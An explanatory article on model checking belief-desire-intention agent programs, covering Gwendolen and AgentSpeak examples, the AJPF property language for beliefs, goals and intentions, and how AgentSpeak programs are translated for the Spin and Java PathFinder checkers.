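# Model checking agent programs against properties of their beliefs, goals and intentions

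## What are an agent program and a model checker?

A model checker is a tool that finds errors in software or hardware by searching every state the system can reach and reporting any execution that breaks a stated requirement. An agent program controls a robot, a vehicle or some other system and decides for itself what to do next. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent program keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (its beliefs), what it is trying to bring about (its desires) and how it has chosen to do so (its intentions). Because these records are data, a requirement can refer to them. For example, an engineer can require that an aircraft's control program never start a take-off while it believes the runway is occupied, and a model checker can test this requirement on every possible execution.

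### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

The scheme comes from philosophy. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman argued that intentions play a distinct part in how people reason about what to do and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave engineering reasons for the idea, using the example of a system that puts arriving aircraft into a landing order. The system needs beliefs because no single sensor reading covers the whole airspace. Wind reports come only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so the system has to remember them. It needs desires because its users set it several objectives at once, and these may conflict.

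The case for intentions is less obvious. The wind can change while the system is working out a landing order, or while the aircraft are following it. A system that recalculates after every change may spend its time calculating when it should be acting, and one that never reconsiders may stick to an order that no longer works. Rao and Georgeff proposed storing the chosen course of action and reconsidering it only when something significant changes. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the sequencing agent kept to its landing order until it believed every aircraft had landed, or stopped believing the next one could land in its slot.

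Rao and Georgeff also had a formal logic of belief, desire and intention, but an agent that proved theorems in that logic before each move could take unboundedly long to act. In their practical systems, they instead stored the three attitudes as plain data structures, which they expected to make the systems easier to build and verify. Rao (1996) observed that implementers had generally done the same. The approach is still in use. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, report dozens of new frameworks a year that combine it with machine learning.

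In such a program, the belief base is the set of statements that the program currently holds true. Some of them come from percepts, which are statements that the sensors or the environment supply. A goal is something the program should bring about. A plan is a rule with three parts: a trigger (the event that the plan responds to), a guard (a condition on the agent's state) and a body (the steps to take). In an example from *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), the trigger is the goal of eating, and the guard holds if the agent believes that it has money and no food. The steps in the body are to set a goal of getting to the shop, buy food, set a goal of getting home, eat, and record the belief that the agent has eaten.

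Once an agent has selected a plan for a goal, the goal and the plan's remaining steps form an intention. Some of those steps may themselves be goals, for which the agent selects further plans. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, describes a cleaning robot whose intention starts with two steps, to go to the room and to vacuum it. When the robot begins the first step, another plan puts three more on top: work out a route, follow it, and enter the room. The intention is therefore a stack with the next step on top. Each row also records the event or goal that put the step there, so the stack shows that the robot is following a route in order to reach the room.

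### A robot that searches for survivors

Gwendolen is a BDI programming language whose designers meant its programs to be model checked. They at first intended it only for testing their tools, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster later wrote rescue, satellite and aircraft examples in it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the rescue example in full. In it, a robot searches a grid for a person buried by an earthquake, and may leave once it has found the person or believes the area is empty.

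The version below is shorter than the original. It gives each square one name instead of two coordinates, starts the robot on a square, and leaves out a message to a second robot that lifts rubble. The words after the double slashes are labels for the reader and don't affect the program.

```
Beliefs
  square(a), square(b), at(a)

Goal
  leave

Rules
  B area_empty   :- ~(B square(S) & ~B empty(S));
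  B unchecked(S) :- B square(S) & ~B at(S)
                    & ~B empty(S) & ~B human(S);

Plans
  // MOVE ON
  +!leave : { B at(S), ~B human(S), B unchecked(T) }
            <- +empty(S), -at(S), +at(T), move_to(T);
  // LAST SQUARE
  +!leave : { B at(S), ~B human(S), ~B unchecked(T) }
            <- +empty(S), -at(S);
  // HUMAN HERE
  +!leave : { B at(S), B human(S) } <- +found;
  // NOTHING LEFT
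  +!leave : { B area_empty } <- +leave;
  // REPORT
  +found  : { B at(S) } <- +leave;
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `B p` | the agent believes p: it is in the belief base or follows from it by a rule |
| `~B p` | the agent does not believe p |
| `+p`, `-p` | add the belief p, remove the belief p; as a trigger, `+p` is the event of p being new |
| `+!g` | take on the goal g |
| `trigger : { guard } <- body` | a plan |
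| `p :- q` | a rule: conclude p whenever q holds |
| `S`, `T` | variables, which can stand for any square |
| `move_to(T)` | an action, which the program hands over to the motors |

`leave` is an achievement goal, so the robot keeps selecting plans for it until `leave` is in its belief base, which means that the robot believes it may go. The robot infers `area_empty` if it believes that every square is empty, which the rule expresses with a double negative. A square is `unchecked` if the robot is not on it, has not marked it empty and has not seen a human there.

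In the code, `~` stands for the absence of a belief. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen* (2008), distinguished "doesn't believe" from "believes not". The robot marks a square empty when it lacks the belief that a human is there, so it reaches the same conclusion whether the square is empty or its camera is dead. In MOVE ON, the robot adds the belief `at(T)` before it calls on the motors, so it briefly holds a false belief about where it is. If the motors jam, the belief stays false.

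The interpreter runs the program through a reasoning cycle of six stages, labelled A to F in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024). It picks an intention (A), lists the plans that fit it (B) and applies the first on the list (C). If the intention already has steps waiting, B and C continue with those instead. The interpreter then executes one step (D), reads the sensors and collects messages (E), and turns the messages into new intentions (F). A new percept creates its own intention, whose only step is to add the belief to the belief base.

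Suppose the human is under square b. The run then goes as follows, leaving out the turns in which the interpreter discards events that have no plan.

1. In the opening turn the only intention is to take on the goal `leave`. The belief base does not contain `leave`, so stage D registers the goal with a marker for "no plan yet". In stage E the sensors report no human on a.
2. In the next turn stage B compares the goal with the plans. MOVE ON fits, with a for S and b for T. LAST SQUARE does not fit, because b is unchecked. HUMAN HERE and NOTHING LEFT fail too. Stage C puts the four steps of MOVE ON on the intention, and stage D executes the first of them, `+empty(a)`.
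3. Three more turns follow with nothing to plan. They remove `at(a)`, add `at(b)` and move the robot. After the move, stage E brings in the percept `human(b)`, and the interpreter creates an intention to believe it.

After `human(b)` is added to the belief base, `leave` is still missing, so the robot needs a new plan. HUMAN HERE now fits and adds `found`. That event triggers REPORT, which adds `leave` and so achieves the goal. If the sensors had reported nothing on b, the robot would have used LAST SQUARE to mark b empty. The rule would then have yielded `area_empty`, and NOTHING LEFT would have added `leave`.

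### What a model checker does

The robot's fixed program can run in different ways, depending on what the sensors report. A model checker treats each run as a path through a graph. The graph has states, a relation that determines which states can follow which, and a label on each state that lists the facts true there. A state of an agent program is a snapshot of all its data, including beliefs, goals, intentions and the current stage of the cycle. A transition takes the program from one snapshot to the next. The graph branches where more than one state can follow, which happens for the search robot whenever the sensors might report either a human or nothing. Model checking began in 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France arrived at it independently (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, *Model Checking*, 2009).

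Requirements on such a graph need a language that can speak about time. The usual choice here is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on without end:

- □p, "always p", is true of a path if p holds in every state sᵢ.
- ◇p, "eventually p", is true if p holds in at least one sᵢ.
- p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds in some state sⱼ and p holds in every state before it.

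A program satisfies a formula if every path from its starting state does. A safety property, such as □¬crash, requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property, such as ◇home, requires that something good eventually happens.

A small fault in the search robot will show the method at work. Suppose that a programmer takes a short cut in LAST SQUARE. There is no human here and nowhere left to look, so the programmer replaces the body of the plan with `+leave`. The requirement is that whenever the robot believes it may leave, it also believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty:

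□(B leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Dennis and colleagues verified essentially this property of the original program. If each state below combines several turns of the cycle, the faulty program has five states.

| State | Beliefs that matter | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | `at(a)` | s1 if the sensors report a human, s2 if not |
| s1 | `at(a)`, `human(a)`, `found`, `leave` | s1 |
| s2 | `empty(a)`, `at(b)` | s3 if the sensors report a human, s4 if not |
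| s3 | `empty(a)`, `at(b)`, `human(b)`, `found`, `leave` | s3 |
| s4 | `empty(a)`, `at(b)`, `leave` | s4 |

The checker starts in s0, where the requirement holds because the robot does not yet believe that it may leave. It follows the first branch to s1, where the requirement holds because `leave` and `found` are both present. State s1 leads only back to itself, and the checker has already visited it, so the checker returns to s0 and takes the other branch. The requirement holds in s2 and s3. In s4 the belief base contains `leave` but not `found`, and `area_empty` does not follow because the robot never marked b as empty. The requirement fails, and the checker prints the path s0, s2, s4 as a counterexample. On this path, the sensors report nothing on a, then nothing on b, and the robot leaves without concluding that the area is empty. Clarke and colleagues note that some people use model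 checkers for the counterexamples alone, since these show an engineer where to look.

With the original LAST SQUARE restored, the last state has both squares marked empty, and `area_empty` follows from the rule. The search then visits every state and finds no violation. The property therefore holds for all executions, including infinitely long ones, because each stays within those five states.

A liveness property can fail even when no single state is wrong. For example, ◇(B leave) requires that the robot eventually believes it may go. If MOVE ON omits the step `+empty(S)`, then when the robot reaches `b`, `a` counts as unchecked again. The robot goes back to `a`, `b` then counts as unchecked, and the cycle repeats for as long as the sensors report nothing. The checker detects this loop when the path returns to an earlier state without passing through one where `leave` holds, whereas an hour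 of testing would show only that the robot had not left yet.

Testing runs a program on inputs chosen by a tester, so a tester who always hid a human on the grid would never have found the fault in LAST SQUARE. Theorem proving deduces the requirement from a logical description of the system. It can cover infinitely many states but tends to take a skilled person a long time. Model checking doesn't require that skill once the graph and the formula exist, but it can take a lot of computing time and memory.

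The time needed to check an LTL formula grows in proportion to the number of states and exponentially with the length of the formula. Formulas are short, so the number of states is usually the problem. Clarke and colleagues explain that a counter of n bits has 2ⁿ states, and that n processes with m states each may together have mⁿ. Beliefs multiply states in the same way. There are 512 ways to mark squares as empty on a grid of nine, and more than 33 million on a grid of 25. A checker has to visit only the states that the program can reach, and the search robot reaches only a few of these because it searches the squares in a fixed order. Sensor input is harder to limit, since ten independent yes-or-no percepts give 1,024 combinations each time the agent looks. Emerson estimates that simple state-by-state search can handle about a million states. Compact encodings of large sets of states raised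 that limit to 10²⁰ and later 10¹²⁰, but only for systems with enough regularity, and software tends to be less regular than hardware.

### Checking a model and checking the program

In the classical form of the method, the graph comes from a separate, simplified model of the system, which an engineer writes and the checker explores. A favourable verdict applies to the real system only if the model is faithful to it. Sifakis points out that faithfulness is fairly easy to achieve for hardware and much harder for software, where someone must first define exactly what each construct of the programming language does.

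Program model checking removes that step. The checker executes the program's own code, records every point where the execution could have gone another way, and goes back to try the alternatives. Most BDI languages run on Java, so a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java code) can do this for their programs. Dennis and colleagues favour the approach because it checks the program that will actually run, though they concede that it is typically much slower than checking a model. The environment still has to be modelled, because the robot's sensors and the rubble are not part of the code and somebody must decide which percepts the checker should feed in. For the search robot, Dennis and colleagues used a random choice between seeing a human and not seeing one, and the checker explores both outcomes of each choice.

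The fault in LAST SQUARE also shows why it is useful to include beliefs in a requirement. The faulty robot inspects both squares, finds nobody and leaves. This looks correct to an onlooker, and it would satisfy a requirement about the robot's movements alone. Only checking the requirement about its beliefs reveals that the robot left without concluding `area_empty`, which was supposed to justify leaving. Any other plan that relied on that belief would go wrong.

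Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that engineers analyse an ordinary program for what it does and when, but often also need to know why a program that makes its own decisions chose to act as it did. Nobody checks this for human operators. The safety case for an aircraft, for example, usually just assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe. A BDI program's reasons, by contrast, are explicit in the guard of each plan and in the event recorded beside each step of an intention. This raises the field's central question of whether one can verify why an agent acted, as well as what it did.

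## What does it mean for a program to believe, want or intend?

To check why an agent acted, a model checker needs a definition of "the agent believes p" that it can apply to a snapshot of the program. *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems* (Bourahla and Benmohamed, 2005) uses the standard definition from logic, in which an agent believes p if p is true in every world it considers possible. Desires and intentions work the same way, with worlds that the agent wants or has chosen to bring about. But a BDI agent program contains no possible worlds, only a list of beliefs, a queue of events and some stacks of partly completed plans. The alternative is to define each mental term as a test on that data.

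### Three tests on an AgentSpeak program

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues did this for AgentSpeak, a BDI language that Rao designed in 1996. They used AgentSpeak(F), a version that limits the number of beliefs, events and intentions to keep the state space finite.

At any moment an AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, a set of intentions (each a stack of partly executed plans) and a set of events that await a response. Some events come from inside an intention. When the next step of a plan is a goal g, the interpreter creates the event `+!g` and suspends the intention until it has found a plan for g. The suspended stack waits in the event set, attached to its event. The definitions are then:

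- The agent believes p if p is in the belief base.
- The agent intends p if a plan with the trigger `+!p` is in one of its stacks, whether current or suspended.
- The agent desires p if the event `+!p` is waiting in the event set, or if the agent intends p.

Suppose a robot is carrying out a plan for the goal `take(garb,r2)`, which is to bring garbage to a second robot, r2. It has gripped the garbage, and the next step is the goal `go(r2)`. The interpreter creates the event `+!go(r2)` and suspends the stack containing the current plan. The robot now desires `go(r2)` but does not intend it, because it has not chosen a way of getting there. It still intends `take(garb,r2)`, whose plan is in the suspended stack. Once the interpreter puts a plan for `go(r2)` on top, the robot intends both. If the definition of intention covered only the current stacks, the robot would not count as intending `take(garb,r2)`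 while it was choosing a plan for `go(r2)`.

Only achievement goals count in these tests, so under these definitions an agent can act without wanting or intending to. The robot r2, for example, has a single plan, which is to burn garbage when it believes there is some on its square. It burns everything it receives, but because a belief triggers the plan, no goal ever appears in its stacks. A requirement that r2 should intend to burn the garbage would therefore fail, even though the robot works perfectly. An engineer who writes requirements about intentions has to know how the programmer wrote the plans.

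### The cleaning robots

The two robots come from the case study in which Bordini and colleagues applied the definitions. Robot r1 searches a five-by-five grid for two pieces of garbage placed at random. It carries each piece it finds to r2, which stands beside an incinerator at position (2,2), then returns to where it found the piece and resumes the search. The arm of r1 may fail to grip a piece, though never more than twice. The checker has to explore every placement of the garbage and every pattern of failed grips.

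The program for r1 has nine plans. While r1 believes `checking(slots)`, it moves from square to square. When it comes to believe `garbage(r1)`, meaning there is garbage on its square, it takes on three goals in order. For `stop(check)`, it records its position and drops the belief `checking(slots)`. For `take(garb,r2)`, it tries to grip the garbage until it no longer believes any is there, then goes to r2 and lets go. For `continue(check)`, it returns to the recorded position, restores `checking(slots)` and moves to the next square.

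In one earlier version, r1 did not skip r2's square during its search and behaved inconsistently there. In another, the programmer had left the guard of the garbage plan empty, so r1 also reacted to garbage it passed while carrying another piece. The checker found this mistake when it tried placements with a second piece on the route.

The six requirements use Bel, Des and Int for the three tests. "Does" means that the environment will execute the action next. A bare statement such as `garbage(r2)` is true if the environment program currently supplies it as a percept.

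| | Requirement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(Bel r1 garbage(r1) ⇒ ◇garbage(r2)) | Whenever r1 believes there is garbage where it stands, there will be garbage where r2 stands. |
| 2 | □((pos(r1,2,2) ∧ Does r1 drop(garb)) ⇒ ◇Des r1 go(back)) | Whenever r1 is about to drop garbage on r2's square, it will later want to go back. |
| 3 | ◇(Int r1 take(garb,r2) ∧ ◇Does r1 drop(garb)) | At some point r1 intends to take garbage to r2, and it drops garbage then or later. |
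| 4 | ◇(Int r1 continue(check) ∧ Bel r1 checking(slots)) | At some point r1 intends to resume the search and believes that it is searching. |
| 5 | □(Des r1 continue(check) ⇒ ◇Does r1 next(slot)) | Whenever r1 wants to resume the search, it will move on to a next square. |
| 6 | □(Does r1 next(slot) ⇒ (¬pos(r1,2,2) ∧ Bel r1 checking(slots))) | Whenever r1 is about to move on, it is not on r2's square and believes that it is searching. |

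The plan for `continue(check)` makes sense of Requirement 4, which otherwise looks strange. The plan restores the belief `checking(slots)` just before its last step, so the intention and the belief briefly exist together.

Bordini and colleagues checked the requirements with two existing model checkers, Spin and Java PathFinder. Requirements 2 to 6 hold. Requirement 1, which they had thought valid, fails in the following way:

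1. Robot r1 brings the last piece of garbage to r2's square and drops it. Both robots are now on the same square as the garbage, so `garbage(r1)` and `garbage(r2)` are both true, and r1 believes the former.
2. Robot r2 burns the piece, and both statements become false.
3. Robot r1 has not yet updated its beliefs, so `garbage(r1)` is still in its belief base. There is no garbage left anywhere, and `garbage(r2)` will never be true again.

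The belief is stale only until r1 next updates its beliefs, but "always" includes that interval. The robots work correctly and have burned all the garbage. The requirement is wrong because it refers to r1's belief about the garbage instead of the garbage itself. Replacing "r1 believes `garbage(r1)`" with the percept `garbage(r1)` would remove this counterexample, because the percepts for both robots change together when the garbage burns.

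The failure matters for any requirement that combines beliefs and percepts in one formula, because the two change at different times. Requirement 1 was also the only one of the six that concerned the garbage itself. The other five hold, but they concern r1's attitudes, movements and actions, and none requires the grid to end up clean.

### The property language of AJPF

The AgentSpeak definitions fit one language. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, wanted a single way of writing requirements for many. They built the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes from which one can assemble an interpreter for a BDI language, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a program model checker for agents that run on such interpreters. In AJPF, an engineer builds a requirement φ from tests τ on a single state:

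τ ::= B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f) | P(f)

φ ::= τ | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

Here `ag` is the name of an agent and `f` is an atomic statement without variables, such as `at(a)`. The bars separate the alternatives, and φ on the right can be any formula built by the same rules. "And", "implies", □ and ◇ are abbreviations for combinations of these forms.

| Operator | True in a state if |
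|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the agent's beliefs, by whatever method of inference the agent's language uses |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag performed it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

The action operator A(ag, f) refers to an action already taken, whereas "Does" in the AgentSpeak work refers to one yet to be taken. A(ag, f) also stays true until another action changes the environment. The formula □(A(ag, take_off) ⇒ B(ag, runway_clear)) therefore requires the aircraft to keep believing that the runway is clear even after take-off, until the next action. The 2024 manual by Dennis includes another operator that helps here, ID(ag, f), which is true if f is among the steps waiting in one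 of the agent's intentions.

These operators cannot express that an agent formed an intention because of a belief. A formula can require that the agent holds the belief whenever it forms the intention, and a checker can verify this. But whether the belief was the reason depends on the guard of the plan that the agent selected, and the property language has no way to refer to guards or plans.

The temporal operators apply to one run at a time. The only new one is R, "release", the counterpart of "until". The formula φ R ψ is true if ψ holds up to and including the first state where φ holds, or for ever if φ never holds. Engineers need R because AJPF's property files allow "not" only directly in front of a test such as B(ag, f). Instead of ¬(p U q), they write the equivalent formula (¬p) R (¬q).

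A program satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so one must evaluate the whole formula along each run before asking whether it holds on all of them. Dennis and colleagues' printed definition puts "in all runs" inside the clause for U and swaps the two sides of R. However, they say that their operators have the standard LTL meaning, which is the one given here.

The search robot from the previous section, here called s, finds a human in some runs but not in others, because only some runs have a human on the grid. Its program therefore satisfies neither ◇B(s, found) nor ¬◇B(s, found). If "all runs" belonged inside the operator, the failure of the first formula would make the second one true, and the check would wrongly report that the robot never finds anybody.

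### Seven formulas in two states

The previous section's run of the search robot, with the human under square b, provides two states to test. After turn 1 the robot is on square a and has the goal `leave`, but no plan for it. After turn 2 it has carried out the first step of MOVE ON, and `move_to(b)` is one of the remaining steps.

| Formula | After turn 1 | After turn 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
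| B(s, unchecked(b)) | true | true | The statement is not stored, but it follows from the stored beliefs by one of the robot's rules. |
| B(s, human(b)) | false | false | The human is there, but the robot has not sensed it. |
| P(human(b)) | false | false | The environment supplies this percept only when the robot is on b. |
| G(s, leave) | true | true | The robot has taken on the goal and not yet achieved it. |
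| I(s, leave) | false | true | The robot selects a plan in turn 2. |
| ID(s, move_to(b)) | false | true | The action is now among the waiting steps. |
| A(s, move_to(b)) | false | false | The robot has not performed the action yet. |

P(human(b)) is false even though there is a human under b. P depends on the percepts that the environment program provides, so a different environment program could make the same formula true from the start. The temporal formula ◇B(s, found) is true in both states along this run, because the robot will reach b, sense the human and add `found` to its beliefs.

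### Not believing, and believing not

In possible-worlds logic, an agent believes neither p nor its negation if p is true in some of the worlds it considers possible and false in others. An AgentSpeak agent is never undecided in this way, because Bordini and colleagues make a closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the agent's belief base counts as false. Believing "not p" is therefore the same as not believing p.

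A program can therefore satisfy a safety requirement about its beliefs and still act unsafely. Suppose an aircraft must never start its take-off while it believes the runway is occupied. If the runway sensor is dead, the program never gains the belief `occupied`, so the rule permits take-off even if the runway is occupied. Requiring the aircraft to believe that the runway is *not* occupied would not tighten the rule, because under the closed-world assumption the program believes this whenever it lacks the belief `occupied`. The rule needs to require a separate belief, such as `runway_clear`, which the program adds only after a working sensor reports that the runway is clear.

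The AIL classes distinguish the two kinds of negation, so a language built on them can store "not p" as an explicit belief. AJPF's published grammar, however, allows only atomic statements inside B. When Dennis and colleagues explain their approach to safety, they write □B ¬bad and paraphrase it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That paraphrase corresponds to □¬B bad, the form the grammar permits. The two formulas are equivalent only in a language that makes the closed-world assumption.

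A requirement of the form □¬B(ag, bad) is also very easy to satisfy. The introductory example in Dennis's manual checks that a medical robot never believes `bad`, and AJPF finds no errors, but `bad` does not appear anywhere in the robot's program as printed. The example is meant to show how to run the tool, though a real requirement could pass for the same reason if an engineer misspelled the name of a belief.

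### Each language has its own goals

In AJPF, each language's interpreter defines what "belief" and "goal" mean. The AIL classes supply a default, in which an agent has no separate list of goals and the interpreter extracts them from the events recorded in the agent's intentions. Language designers can replace this default, and sometimes must because the languages differ.

One difference between the languages is how they treat a goal that has no applicable plan. In the AgentSpeak(F) translation by Bordini and colleagues, the interpreter removes an event from the queue even if it finds no plan for it, so the agent no longer desires the goal. In Gwendolen, an achievement goal without a plan stays, and the interpreter keeps looking for one. A requirement that the agent keep its goal until it achieves it could therefore fail in AgentSpeak(F) and hold in Gwendolen for what looks like the same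 program.

Gwendolen also has "perform" goals, which Dennis contrasts with achievement goals. The agent executes a plan for a perform goal once, then drops the goal without checking the result. If `goto55` only names a task, it makes little sense to read `G(robot, goto55)` as "the robot wants `goto55` to be true".

In the language GOAL, which Hindriks and others introduced in 2001, an agent has an explicit set of goals as well as a set of beliefs. It drops a goal as soon as its beliefs imply that the goal has been achieved. When it adopts a goal, it also adopts every logical consequence of that goal that it does not already believe. An agent that adopts "the rubble is loaded and the gate is shut" also acquires the goal that the gate is shut, unless it already believes this. Dennis and colleagues describe how to build a GOAL interpreter from the AIL classes, representing the agent's basic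 capabilities as perform goals. They had to change the method that reads off goals so that it returned only achievement goals, because otherwise G would have included the agent's own actions among the things the agent wanted.

Even within Gwendolen, "goal" can mean different things. Under a rule in one of the manual's examples, rubble is at square (2,2) if the robot is holding rubble and is at (2,2). Plan guards apply such rules to goals, so the guard `G rubble_at_22` is true if the robot has the two separate goals of holding rubble and being at (2,2). The manual defines the property `G(ag, f)` more narrowly, as f appearing in the goal base. By that definition, `G(robot, rubble_at_22)` is false in the same state.

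### What shallow modalities leave out

A modality is an operator, such as "believes that" or "intends that", which turns one statement into another. Dennis and colleagues call their modalities shallow because each behaves like an ordinary yes-or-no test on the state, with no logic of its own. The possible-worlds operators are much richer. In Bourahla and Benmohamed's version, each world is a branching tree of states, and three relations connect a state in one world to the worlds the agent believes possible, those it desires and those it intends. An agent believes φ in a state if φ is true throughout the part of the belief worlds reachable from that state. φ can be any formula, so it may contain "or", temporal operators and further beliefs.

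Beliefs in this logic are closed under logical consequence, so the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof. This is because if p and "p implies q" are both true in every world the agent considers possible, q is true in all of them too. No real program does this. The search robot concludes `area_empty` from its beliefs about single squares only because the programmer wrote a rule for it. Without the rule, it could believe that every square is empty and still not believe that the area is. For checking a program, the shallow test is more accurate here because it gives the same result as the program's own guards.

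A possible-worlds agent can believe that the human is on a or b without believing either in particular. AJPF cannot express this. It can express B(s, human(a)) ∨ B(s, human(b)), but that formula is true only if the robot believes one of the two in particular. The nearest substitute is a new atomic belief, such as `human_somewhere`, that the programmer adds by hand.

Quantifiers can be used only as shorthand for lists. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the search robot never believes it sees a human, then for every square, it eventually believes it has been there. On their three-by-three grid, "every square" stands for nine formulas of the form ◇B(s, at(x,y)) joined by "and", and a larger grid would need a longer formula. The AgentSpeak language similarly allows "every agent" and "some agent" because the list of agents is finite. The 2024 version of AJPF also accepts an underscore that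 matches any value, so a requirement can mention a request to help a human at some position without listing the positions.

The largest loss is the ability to express beliefs about beliefs. Bourahla and Benmohamed give the example of a program that passes on news to a receiver only when it believes that the receiver does not have it yet. They want to check that if the sender believes an item of news, it will eventually believe that the receiver will come to believe it. The AJPF grammar does not allow this formula, because it puts one agent's belief inside another's. Evaluating the formula also requires specifying what the sender believes about the receiver. Bourahla and Benmohamed assumed that the sender knows nothing about how the receiver works except that it is in one of two states.

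A programmer using a BDI language would more likely give the sender an atomic belief such as `has_news(receiver)`. AJPF treats this as a mere name, with no connection to what the receiver believes. The connection is nevertheless something one can check, with a formula that has no nested beliefs:

□(B(sender, has_news(receiver)) ⇒ B(receiver, news))

If the formula holds, the sender is never wrong when it believes that the receiver has the news. The formula can fail for the same reason as the first requirement on the cleaning robots. If the receiver forgets the news, the sender's belief is out of date until another message corrects it.

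## How does a model checker explore an agent program?

The tests for belief, goal and intention apply to one snapshot of an agent program, and the temporal operators apply to a run of snapshots. The program file contains no snapshots or runs, so a tool has to execute the program, take the snapshots, and go back to every point where the run could have gone differently. In 2003, researchers built such tools by translating AgentSpeak programs into the input languages of existing checkers. Later they ran the agent's own interpreter inside a checker.

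### Translating the agent into Promela

Spin is a model checker for systems made of several processes. Its users describe these systems in a language called Promela. Bordini and colleagues wrote a translator that turns an AgentSpeak(F) program into Promela. Promela has no strings, so the translator assigns a number to every name in the program, such as `garbage` or `r2`.

Promela needs a fixed size for every data structure, so the user has to tell the translator how large each part of the agent can get. These are the main limits:

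| Limit | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| MBel | beliefs in the belief base at any moment |
| MEv | events waiting for a response |
| MInt | plans in progress, counted over all intentions |
| MAct | actions waiting for the environment to execute them |
| MMsg | messages waiting for the agent to read them |

Further limits cover the number of terms in a belief, conditions in a guard and variables in a plan, and a tool could read these off the program text. But the limits in the table depend on how the program behaves. To set MEv, for example, the user has to judge how quickly the environment will change. If a limit is too low, an assertion in the Promela code fails and the verification stops, so the error does not lead to a false verdict.

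Promela processes communicate through channels, which are queues of fixed length. The translator also uses channels to store the agent's data. Each agent has a channel `b` for its belief base, `e` for its events, `m` for incoming messages and `i` for the plans that are ready to run. A belief such as `pos(r2,2,2)` becomes a row of numbers in `b`, one for `pos` and one for each term. The user writes the environment as a separate process, which shares two more channels with all the agents. The environment puts percepts into `p`, and the agents put the actions they request into `a`.

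Stacks of half-finished plans are harder to store in a queue, so the translator turns the body of each plan into a procedure that executes one step per call. It also sets up a table with a row for each plan in progress. Each row records the plan, its next step, the values of its variables and the event that triggered it. If that event was a goal set by another plan, the row also records the other plan's row number.

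The agent then repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. It reads the first message in `m`.
2. It compares the percepts in `p` with the beliefs in `b`, adds what is new, removes what has gone, and appends an event to `e` for each change.
3. It takes the first event from `e` and tries the plans in the order in which the programmer wrote them. When a trigger and guard match, it fills a free row of the table and puts the row's number into `i`.
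4. It takes the first row number from `i` and calls that plan's procedure. If the plan has more steps, the number usually goes to the back of `i`, so that the agent's intentions take turns.

Suppose r1, the cleaning robot from the previous section, reaches a square with garbage. Step 2 copies `garbage(r1)` into `b` and appends the event to `e`. Once the event reaches the front of the queue, step 3 finds the garbage plan and enters it in, say, row 0. The plan's first step is the goal `stop(check)`. The plan's procedure sends the event `+!stop(check)` to `e`, tagged with 0, but does not put 0 back into `i`, so the garbage plan waits. In a later cycle, step 3 finds the plan for `stop(check)` and enters it in row 1, with row 0 as its parent. After the last step of that plan, its procedure frees row 1 and puts 0 back into `i`, and the garbage plan resumes.

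Each of the four steps is atomic, so no other process can act during it. Between steps, any other agent may act, and Spin tries every order, which covers all the relative speeds at which the robots might run. In the counterexample to the first requirement on the cleaning robots, which Spin found this way, r2 burns the last piece of garbage before r1 reaches step 2 and updates its beliefs.

The translator replaces each test for belief, desire or intention in a requirement with code that inspects the channels and the table. The result is an ordinary LTL formula, which Spin can process by itself.

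The same group also wrote a translator from AgentSpeak(F) to Java, for the checker Java PathFinder (JPF). The Java version has the same structure, but plans in progress are objects, and data structures can grow as needed. This removes most of the limits, although the user must still make sure that nothing grows too large. Users can write the environment in Java instead of learning Promela, and in principle JPF can also check any Java code that the agent calls. However, JPF works through compiled Java instructions and is considerably slower than Spin.

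Dennis, Farwer and colleagues (2008) described a drawback of both translators in *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs*. Somebody has to work out how to encode beliefs, goals and intentions in the checker's own states, and redo at least part of this work for every new agent language. The generated models were also very hard to read, which makes it difficult to confirm that the Promela code behaves like the AgentSpeak program. This matters because Spin checks only the Promela code.

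### Running the interpreter inside the checker

Dennis and colleagues designed the AIL classes for building new interpreters, having rejected the simpler option of giving JPF an existing interpreter together with the agent program. Many agent languages have interpreters written in Java, which JPF can run, but it would use a prohibitive amount of time and memory on irrelevant code, such as the code that parses the program text. It would also have no convenient way to determine what the agent believes. Interpreters built from the AIL classes are meant to avoid both problems.

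An AIL interpreter consists of data structures and rules for changing them. The following rule adds a belief:

⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩ → ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S′⟩

BB is the belief base, `+b : I` is an intention whose next step is to add the belief b, and S is the current stage of the reasoning cycle. The rule adds b to the belief base, removes the step from the intention and moves to stage S′. In Java, each rule is a class with one method that tests whether the rule applies and another that applies it. To build an interpreter, a language designer assigns rules to the stages of the reasoning cycle and writes new rules where the AIL has none that fit.

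A parser first turns the program text into an agent object that holds the beliefs, plans and intentions. AJPF then places all the agents and the requirement in a controller. The controller runs an agent through one reasoning cycle, checks the requirement, and repeats.

JPF executes the controller, which is an ordinary Java program. JPF is a Java virtual machine, written in Java and running on top of the computer's normal one. Unlike a normal virtual machine, JPF can backtrack. At the end of each path, it returns to the most recent choice with an untried option.

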